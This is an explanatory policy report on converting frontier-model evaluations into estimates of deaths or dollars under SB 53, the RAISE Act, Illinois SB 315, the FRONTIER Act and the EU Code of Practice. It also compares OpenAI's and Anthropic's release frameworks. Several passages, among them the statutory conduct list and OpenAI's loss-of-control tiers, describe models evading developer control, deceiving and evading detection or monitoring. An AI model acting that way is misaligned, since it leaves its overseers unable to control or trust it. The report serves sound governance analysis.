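# Can pre-deployment evaluations estimate whether an AI model crosses numeric harm thresholds?

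## What would it take to estimate a model's harm in deaths or dollars?

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems available at a given time, test them before release for dangerous abilities, chiefly in biology, chemistry and hacking. Some governments now require developers to publish what they find. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, defines the harm it addresses as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident to which a model "materially" contributed. The statute, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments before or when they release a new model.

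The tests measure the share of questions a model answers correctly or the share of exercises it completes. To convert a score of 80% into deaths or dollars, someone has to estimate who would use the model to do harm, how often they would try, how much the model would help them and how much harm each successful attempt would cause. Capability evaluations, uplift studies, threat models and risk models each supply part of this information.

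### What each method produces

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually by scoring it on set tasks. The most common form is the benchmark, a standard set of tasks that researchers can run on different models. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) base their estimates on benchmarks largely because these cost little and work across many systems. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, concluded that benchmarks mainly indicate whether a capability exists and give little idea of how likely anyone is to use it or with what consequences.

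An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with a model than with a stated alternative. Researchers typically assign participants at random to work with or without the model, give both groups the same task, and compare their results. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 16 people with experience of running such studies, calls the name "uplift" a misnomer because the difference can be zero or negative.

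An uplift figure depends on the alternative the model is compared with. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, the comparison group often gets ordinary internet access. Some studies allow only the online resources of 2023, because search engines and web pages now contain so much AI output. Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts the UK AI Safety Institute, which ties uplift studies to harmful tasks and bad actors, with OpenAI, which has used "uplift" for the improvement of one model version over another. Anyone comparing two uplift figures, or converting them into casualties, therefore needs to check which alternative and which definition each one uses.

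A threat model describes, in words, a sequence of events that could lead to harm, including who might cause it and what part the AI would play. The term comes from computer security, where it means looking for dangers to a system. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that in discussions of frontier AI, it often refers instead to dangers the system poses to others.

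A risk model is a threat model with numbers attached to its steps, so it gives a likelihood and an amount of harm. (Many authors use the two terms interchangeably.) It is the only one of the four methods whose output is in the same units as the law. Murray and colleagues suggest that the output might be a specific percentage probability that annual cyber damage exceeds a specific dollar amount. They also see an advantage in making predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and recorded losses do not change, its builders have strong evidence of a mistake somewhere, whereas a prediction that risk will rise "significantly" is consistent with almost any outcome.

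### From a capability to harm

A model's ability leads to deaths or losses only if someone tries to do harm, the model helps them, the attempt succeeds, and damage follows. Ziosi and colleagues describe a simple case in which criminals of moderate means extort money from small businesses. AI assistance reduces the skill and time needed for each stage of the crime, so the criminals attack more often and succeed more often, and the businesses lose more.

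In that example, the model affects more than one link at once. It could also lead people to try who otherwise never would have, or make each success more destructive. A benchmark score mostly shows whether the model can do the work at one stage. In this sense, Jackson and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves.

SB 53 also covers some cases in which the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. In those cases, the first link concerns the model's own tendencies, which are hard to predict from its abilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that showing a system can complete a task is weak evidence of when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed.

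The standard way to put numbers on the chain is a product of three terms:

**risk = frequency × probability of success × size of harm**

Frequency is how often someone or something sets the sequence of events going. The probability is the chance that the sequence, once begun, runs all the way to harm. The last term is the harm that results when it does. For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues divide the frequency in two, which gives:

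**expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per successful attempt**

Multiplying attempts per year by the share that succeed and by deaths per success gives deaths per year. The same calculation works for harm in dollars.

The probability of success can usually be broken down further. If an attempt needs *k* steps and all of them must succeed, its probability is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ, where each *p* is the chance of completing that step given that the earlier ones succeeded. This product can't exceed its smallest factor. A model that scores very well on a test of one step may therefore hardly change the overall probability, because nearly everyone still fails at another step that the model doesn't help with. But a modest gain at the step where most attempts used to fail may raise the overall probability several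 times over. If an attacker has several independent routes to the same end, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)…, where each *P* is the chance that a given route works.

Tests can inform only some of these factors. No benchmark measures how many people want to commit mass murder or would try extortion if it were easier. Murray and colleagues estimate such figures, and the link between test scores and real success rates, using historical rates, incident reports and expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical judgements from experts where data are missing. They have developed this approach into a six-step method and applied it to cyber attacks.

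Multiplying average values gives the right average only when the terms do not vary together. Here they probably do, since a tool that makes attacks more likely to succeed should also attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations do not capture this relationship.

### Averages and extremes

Expected harm is the average harm per year, found by weighting each outcome by its probability. Frequent small losses and a very rare disaster can have the same expected harm.

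Exceedance probability is the chance that harm passes a stated number in a stated period or event. It fits a legal threshold such as 50 deaths more closely than average harm does, but it can't be calculated from the average alone, because it depends on how harm is spread between ordinary and extreme outcomes.

Existing estimates are also weakest for extreme events. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess and a plausible range, but the range describes the experts' uncertainty about the average, not the full spread of possible events. They warn that this probably understates total risk when a few enormous events account for much of the harm, and they would model those events separately. This is a serious gap for a law aimed at catastrophes.

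### Three kinds of threshold

People in this field speak of "thresholds" for at least three different things.

A **harm threshold** is a number of deaths, injuries or dollars above which a law or policy counts harm as catastrophic, critical or severe. It specifies how severe the harm must be, but not how likely. California's thresholds are 50 people and $1 billion. One AI company sets its own far higher. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's definition of "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

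A **capability threshold** describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. The same company has a "High" threshold for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and it chooses in advance which test scores would suggest that a model may have reached it. Its documents contain a number for harm and numbers for test performance, but the assessors found no quantitative probabilities in its statements of how much risk it would tolerate, so nothing links the test scores to the amount of harm.

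A **risk threshold** is a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. They also note that OpenAI's 2023 safety framework confusingly used the name "risk thresholds" for limits defined by capability.

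Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle but capability thresholds are more practical, so they propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, model the main routes to harm, and find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. Testers would then check for that capability, which is much easier to measure than risk. In 2024, however, they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that was. They argue that leaving out likelihood can make a capability threshold too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model and society may strengthen its defences.

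Two years later Ziosi and colleagues still describe capability thresholds as the usual practice. SB 53 fits that practice by having developers set thresholds for identifying "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The statute has no numerical risk threshold linking its harm threshold to those capability thresholds, so whoever writes the developer's framework has to link them, with a risk model or by judgement.

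### What "crosses the threshold" leaves out

Before release, a model has no death toll to measure, so the claim that it "crosses the 50-death threshold" must be about probability. The claim leaves three things unstated.

The first is a probability. Almost any capable and widely used model has some chance, perhaps a tiny one, of contributing to a disaster. The threshold therefore needs a minimum probability somewhere between any chance at all, which every such model would meet, and certainty, which none would meet until the disaster had happened. California's "foreseeable and material risk" standard excludes far-fetched and trivial risks but doesn't specify a probability.

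The claim also needs to specify a time period, because the chance of harm grows the longer a model is available. A risk that looks negligible over one year may not be negligible over twenty. The period also affects what a risk model can leave out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios favour kinds of attack that have been common in the past, but they think this may be justified because they look only twelve months ahead, and wholly new kinds of attack probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over that time.

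An estimate also needs a baseline, the situation without the model, against which to measure the model's effect. Terrorists, extortionists and hackers were active before language models existed, and some of the harm they do next year would have happened anyway. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model, or competitors' models. The same model can look nearly harmless compared with its competitors but alarming compared with a world without AI. That world seems a neutral baseline, but it is becoming harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks carried out without AI to become scarce as AI spreads into ordinary operations. For a model that escapes human control, there is no comparable earlier record.

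*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a risk threshold is specific enough if several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on the same model. A threshold that states only an amount of harm fails this test because it leaves out the probability and the time period. Two evaluators could agree on every number in a risk model and still disagree about whether the AI model crosses the threshold, because one applies it to a 1% chance over a decade and the other to a 10% chance within a year.

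### Estimating before release

A few decisions may determine most of the risk, so the estimate has to be made before them to be useful. Koessler and colleagues have in mind decisions such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. At that stage, however, many of the formula's inputs do not yet exist.

Before a model is deployed, nobody knows who will use it, what they will want, or which tools and permissions they will give it. Other companies will build it into products, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that many harms emerge only at that stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that some faults in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), such as reliance on outdated information, may show up only in real use.

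A second unknown is how well safeguards will work after release. A developer can test them beforehand, but many are new, and Ziosi and colleagues note that some have no sustained record under real conditions. An estimate that assumes safeguards will work could be badly wrong if users find a way around them.

The model's usable ability can also grow after testing. Evaluators may give it less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have, in which case the results understate what those users can do with it. Results can also overstate a model's ability, for instance if the test questions were in its training data. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses part of this problem by requiring developers to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for later gains in capability, tests that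 failed to bring out everything the model could do, and safeguards that people circumvent or switch off.

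## What numbers do the laws set, and what do they leave undefined?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI, and all three use nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. The definition comes from California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. A bill in Congress uses most of the same wording. In the European Union, developers instead set their own thresholds.

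### California's definition, clause by clause

SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, requires a catastrophic risk to be a "foreseeable and material risk" from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Because the list includes storage and use, the definition also covers unreleased models, such as one stolen from a company's servers or one that only its staff use.

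The chapter defines twelve terms, including "affiliate" and "model weight", but not "foreseeable" or "material". A developer therefore has to decide how remote a possibility can be and still be foreseeable, and to whom. A specialist in bioterrorism would foresee routes to harm that a product manager would not.

The model must then "materially contribute" to the harm. It need not be the only cause, but the statute has no test for how large its contribution must be.

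The harm must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so 51 serious injuries and no deaths would be enough. "Serious injury" has no definition either, so an estimator would have to decide whether a week in hospital counts. For many kinds of attack, that choice could make the count several times larger or smaller.

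Property can be tangible or intangible. A fall in the value of shares does not count, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the final bill. It is less clear whether ransom payments, the cost of restoring computer systems, and sales lost while systems are down all count as "damage to, or loss of, property", though they make up much of what people usually mean by the cost of a cyberattack.

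All of the harm must arise from "a single incident", another term without a definition, which makes it hard to know what to do with a series of linked attacks. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
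- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition applies if a person builds a biological weapon with a model's expert help, but it applies to a cyberattack that a person carries out with a model's help only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight or escaped control. The bill was broader in July 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, its list of dangerous capabilities then included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Uplift studies of human hackers therefore measure a kind of help that the final definition mostly leaves out. Tests of models that carry out attacks on their own are closer to what the law covers.

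Finally, the statute excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government and from harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. It also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). This last exclusion is a rough baseline, because it removes what a person could have found without AI.

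The 50-person figure matters more before release than afterwards. The assessments a developer publishes before release need only address risks above that threshold. But developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, and these include a loss of control that causes a single death or bodily injury, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk.

### From "mass casualties" to 50 people

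California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, introduced in 2024, did not set a number of deaths for "critical harm". In the June 2024 version, which the same committee analysed in *SB 1047* (2024), the term included "mass casualties" from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed autonomously. For cyberattacks, the harm could come from one incident or several related ones. The term also covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

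This vaguer definition came with much heavier duties than those in SB 53. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol specifying tests sufficient to give "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It could not have released a model that posed such a risk, and from 2028 it would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe to act, but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a working group, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

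The July 2025 draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By the 5 September version, the drafters had lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50, removed "scheme, or course of conduct", and limited the financial criterion to property damage.

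It is hard to say whether these changes made the threshold stricter overall. A single attack that killed 60 people would exceed the final threshold but not the July one. A string of connected attacks that killed 150 people would have exceeded the July threshold, but it might not count under the final text if no single incident killed or injured more than 50.

The public record contains little explanation for the numbers. SB 53 opens with sixteen findings on evidence, transparency and the risks of advanced models, but none gives a reason for choosing 50 people or $1 billion. In September the Assembly committee listed the main changes made to the bill to meet opponents' concerns, such as a higher revenue threshold and the removal of independent audits. The list does not include the reduction from 100 people to 50, perhaps because that change widened the bill and the listed changes narrowed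 it. The $1 billion figure is twice the one in SB 1047, and neither the findings nor the committee's summary gives a reason for the increase.

Lawmakers did not explain why they chose 50, which makes borderline cases harder to settle. If they had said, for instance, that 50 was the point at which local hospitals can no longer cope, a developer could use that purpose to decide which injuries are serious enough to count.

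The numbers may also stay in place for a long time. SB 53 directs the California Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by January 2027. It does not require this for "catastrophic risk". That definition also does not adjust its $1 billion threshold for inflation, so the threshold will represent a smaller real loss each year unless the legislature changes it.

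### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes how the two differed at that stage. New York's threshold was 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's frontier model. If another person's actions came between the model and the harm, the developer's activities counted only if they were a "substantial factor" in the harm and that person's conduct was a foreseeable, probable and preventable result of them. The act also barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

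Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the basis of agreed amendments, which New York enacted in March 2026. Gluck's updated comparison describes the amended definition of catastrophic risk as identical to California's, so the number of people needed to reach New York's threshold is half what it was. The amendments also removed the "substantial factor" test and the rule that would have made the threshold most consequential, a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk.

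Large developers must still file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in New York, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, not danger. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also reports that the maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

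Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, had the same 50-person and $1 billion thresholds and the same exclusions.

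The Illinois law adds an independent audit, the first that any state has required of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue from 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In the earlier text, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, explains any departures from them and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor does not have to estimate the risk separately. A company could pass the audit by following its own framework, even if the framework's way of judging risk were poor.

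Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which is separate from the law that Pritzker signed, used a harm threshold for the opposite purpose. It would have protected developers from liability for critical harm, meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, limits this protection to developers that did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and that published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Because the protection covers only critical harm, a developer might be liable for an accident that seriously injured 99 people but not for one that seriously injured 100.

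### The federal proposal

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill keeps California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and its requirement that the harm come from a single incident. It changes the list of conduct by replacing "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available" and by adding cyber weapons to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Help to human hackers could therefore count again, at least where they are developing or releasing what qualifies as a cyber weapon.

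The bill also comes closer than the state laws to limiting how much risk is acceptable. Companies in its highest tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would assess whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

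The definition therefore includes probability but sets no number for it. The limit would also vary between models, since one that promised large medical benefits could carry more risk than one built for entertainment. To apply the test strictly, a verifier would need to estimate the risk and the benefits and express both in the same unit, which the bill does not provide. Instead, organisations applying for a licence would propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. An official in the Department of Commerce would decide whether these were adequate, so two licensed verifiers could use quite different methods.

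According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The bill defines the risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, but doesn't specify how likely the harm must be or how soon it must be expected.

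The summary also repeats the 50-person and $1 billion figures without explaining them. The bill would let officials raise the computing, revenue and spending levels that determine which companies it covers, taking account of inflation and other factors, but it would not let them raise the harm threshold.

If Congress passed the bill, states could no longer impose new substantive duties on developers for transparency, audits or incident reporting on catastrophic risks. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws this clause targets. LegiScan's legislative tracking record, *US HB9925* (2026), lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills that left committee that summer had reached the House floor.

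### Europe leaves the threshold to developers

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with "systemic risk". Providers can meet those duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, but they may also show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

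The final text of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets no numeric harm threshold comparable to 50 people or $1 billion. For each systemic risk it identifies, a company that signs the Code normally has to define "tiers", which are measurable capability thresholds, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company may also include risk estimates in these tiers. It has to explain why using them keeps the risk acceptable and forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached.

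Companies that sign the Code also have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, which none of the three state laws requires. The estimate can be in numbers or just in words, such as a rating of "moderate" or a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. The Code's example of a numerical estimate combines a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, but leaves both ranges blank, as "X-Y%" and "X-Y EUR damage". The Code requires companies to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to model and estimate risk, but doesn't specify which ones.

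A company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable by criteria it sets itself. Otherwise it has to hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then assess the risks again. SB 53 puts no such condition on release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees some protection in the requirement to fix the criteria in advance, since a company then can't quietly relax them when a release date approaches. A company can still set lenient criteria, but it must justify them to the EU's AI Office.

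### What developers must do before release

The table compares the texts. It includes SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act only for historical context, because neither is in force.

| Law or bill | Harm threshold | Link between model and harm | Main duties before release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (June 2024 version) | "Mass casualties", or $500 million for some kinds of harm | "Causing or enabling" | Safety protocol, risk assessment, audit certificate from 2028; no release at "unreasonable risk" | Vetoed in 2024 |
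| California SB 53 | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | "Materially contribute" | Published framework and summary of risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (June 2025 version) | 100 or more people or at least $1 billion | "Caused or materially enabled" | Published safety protocol; no release at "unreasonable risk" | Replaced by amendment |
| New York RAISE Act (amended) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus a disclosure statement | Takes effect January 2027 |
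| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 or more people or at least $1 billion | "Caused or materially enabled" | Published protocol and report, as conditions for protection from liability | Bill, separate from SB 315 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | "Materially contribute" | Framework, risk report and yearly audit; independent verification for the largest companies | Introduced July 2026; in committee in September |
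| EU Code of Practice | None; companies define their own tiers | Risks "stemming from the model" | Framework, risk estimate and report to the AI Office; no release unless the company finds the risk acceptable | Voluntary; Commission enforcement of the underlying rules since August 2026 |

The heaviest duties in the state laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish basic information about it, such as its intended uses, but not a summary of its risk assessments.

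In SB 53, the framework and the summary of risk assessments are also separate documents. The framework describes in general how a company sets its capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and decides whether to release a model. The summary covers one model and must include the results of its assessments. A company can publish it as part of a system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a new model. The company may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety if it describes what it removed and why. Outsiders may therefore see the conclusion about a model but not the evidence needed to check it.

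### No probability and no prescribed method

Like SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws set no probability or time period. SB 53's wording also adds a second layer of uncertainty, because developers have to look for capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk, which is itself a risk that the model will contribute to harm. Suppose a developer's experts think there is a 10% chance that a model can give expert-level help with a weapon, and a 1% chance that such help would lead to more than 50 casualties. SB 53 does not specify whether the combined chance of 0.1% is material.

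SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, which would have banned some releases, also left this undefined. Both relied on the word "unreasonable", so regulators and courts would probably have had to work out an acceptable probability case by case. Current state laws avoid that dispute because companies can release a model whatever their assessment finds, as long as they publish the required information and follow their own framework.

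The state laws also don't prescribe a way to make the estimate. The Assembly committee noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. Gluck observes that neither California's law nor New York's mandates specific tests, which leaves it unclear how much testing is enough. A company could comply by building a full risk model or by relying on a few benchmarks and its staff's judgement.

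SB 53 prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest estimate that turns out to be badly wrong would therefore probably not break this rule. It would also be hard to show that the estimate was unreasonable when the company made it, because there is no agreed method to compare it against.

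Regulators could still add more detailed requirements. New York's act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services with broad power to make rules, and Morrison Foerster notes that the office may impose additional reporting or publication requirements. Such rules might require companies to state a probability, a time period and the method behind them, but the act does not require the office to do this.

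## How do developers turn the legal numbers into release decisions?

The state laws leave each developer to work out how "more than 50 people" applies to a model it is about to release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, repeats the legal figures in its framework but bases its decisions on written descriptions of capability levels. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts the legal figures in a separate compliance document. Its public risk assessments define catastrophe differently and conclude with ratings such as "very low". Neither company's framework contains an estimate of the deaths or dollars of damage that a particular model would cause.

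### OpenAI: from 50 deaths to three tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it needs under the European Code of Practice.

OpenAI's document covers harms including those in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 fatalities, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. California's wording is similar, but the statute counts deaths and serious injuries together, whereas OpenAI's sentence mentions only fatalities. An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200 would exceed the statutory threshold but not OpenAI's figure. The word "including" leaves room for such cases, and OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that it addresses catastrophic risks as the statute defines them. Even so, a risk model built around OpenAI's sentence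 would undercount incidents that meet the statutory threshold.

In other respects, OpenAI's definition is wider than the law. Its cyber category covers help to human attackers, which the final text of California's SB 53 mostly leaves out. The definition also includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which has no counterpart in SB 53. The remaining categories are loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

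After OpenAI identifies these categories, it models how each could lead to severe harm. OpenAI says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for every category except manipulation. It doesn't include either estimate in the framework or specify whether they are numbers or words. It says that it estimates risk "where appropriate and practicable" by using risk tiers. Each tier describes what a model could do or help someone do, so it is a capability threshold despite its name.

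| Tier | Cyber offence | Chemical and biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help equivalent to public resources, or technical help with known kinds of attack | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| 2 | Removes bottlenecks that stop small organisations from expanding their attacks | Gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks; can reliably evade several kinds of detection |
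| 3 | Attacks many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | Surpasses the best humans on most complex projects; monitoring cannot rule out that it evades control |

No tier includes a number of deaths, an amount of money or a probability. OpenAI says its cyber tiers incorporate "risk estimates and other suitable metrics", but the descriptions do not include them.

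To place a model in a tier, OpenAI first runs automated tests that measure proxies for dangerous abilities. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a new tier. Some tests are better at ruling a tier out than confirming it, because a poor score can show that a model lacks an ability, but a good score doesn't prove that the model could use it in a real attack. OpenAI therefore also considers evidence from outside evaluators and from specialists who try to get dangerous help from the model. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence.

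OpenAI builds some caution into that judgement. It treats test results as a lower bound on what users may later get from the model, and it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model. The stated reason was that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, rather than any estimate of damage.

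The last step is to decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. OpenAI says it considers the scale and probability of harm and adds a safety margin. If the risk is too high, it does not deploy the model until it has added safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, it records why, along with foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that reasoning. However, the framework does not specify the acceptable level of risk or the size of the margin. The legal figures help determine which risks OpenAI examines, but they have no visible role in the release decision.

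### A higher harm threshold with nearly the same tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a voluntary safety policy, sets its harm threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is at least 40 times California's threshold for casualties and 200 times its threshold for damage. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

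The descriptions of tiers 2 and 3 for chemical and biological weapons match the "High" and "Critical" thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word. The top cyber tier is also nearly identical, and the middle one is very similar. If each harm threshold determined its own capability thresholds, the lower harm threshold should usually lead to stricter tiers, because a model could be too weak to help kill thousands of people but strong enough to help kill 60.

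For biological weapons, this may be reasonable. A novice who could make a known biological weapon might kill 60 people or 6,000, so the same ability could be the right one to worry about in both cases. It is harder to defend for cyberattacks, which can cause almost any amount of damage. A model below tier 2 might help cause an attack that costs $2 billion without coming close to enabling one that costs $300 billion. OpenAI would need a risk model, or at least an argument, to show that tier 2 is the right place to become concerned about a $1 billion loss, but the governance framework includes neither.

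The *Preparedness Framework* is clearer about who makes the decision. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results. It can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. It then recommends whether to deploy the model. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI says it would halt further development until it had specified the safeguards.

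Under the framework, safeguards are adequate if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is a judgement about risk without a number, so the framework lacks the risk threshold that Koessler and colleagues would use to derive capability thresholds.

### Anthropic uses two definitions of catastrophe

Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.1, 2026), does not use the legal thresholds. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what the company calls its plain meaning, which is the most severe potential harms from AI, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The company declines to adopt a statutory definition and covers laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. An attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but far too small to count under this policy.

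Anthropic addresses SB 53 in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it announced shortly before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The framework uses tiers to evaluate what models can do in cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI sabotage, and loss of control. The announcement doesn't describe the individual tiers or explain how they relate to the law's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion.

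The *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets its own capability thresholds in words. One applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Another concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The policy does include a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but it measures the rate of progress rather than harm. A model can meet it by contributing to a doubling of that rate.

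Once a model reaches one of these thresholds, the policy recommends that its developer give a "strong argument" that the model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it on its own. It also acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas about what makes a good risk assessment.

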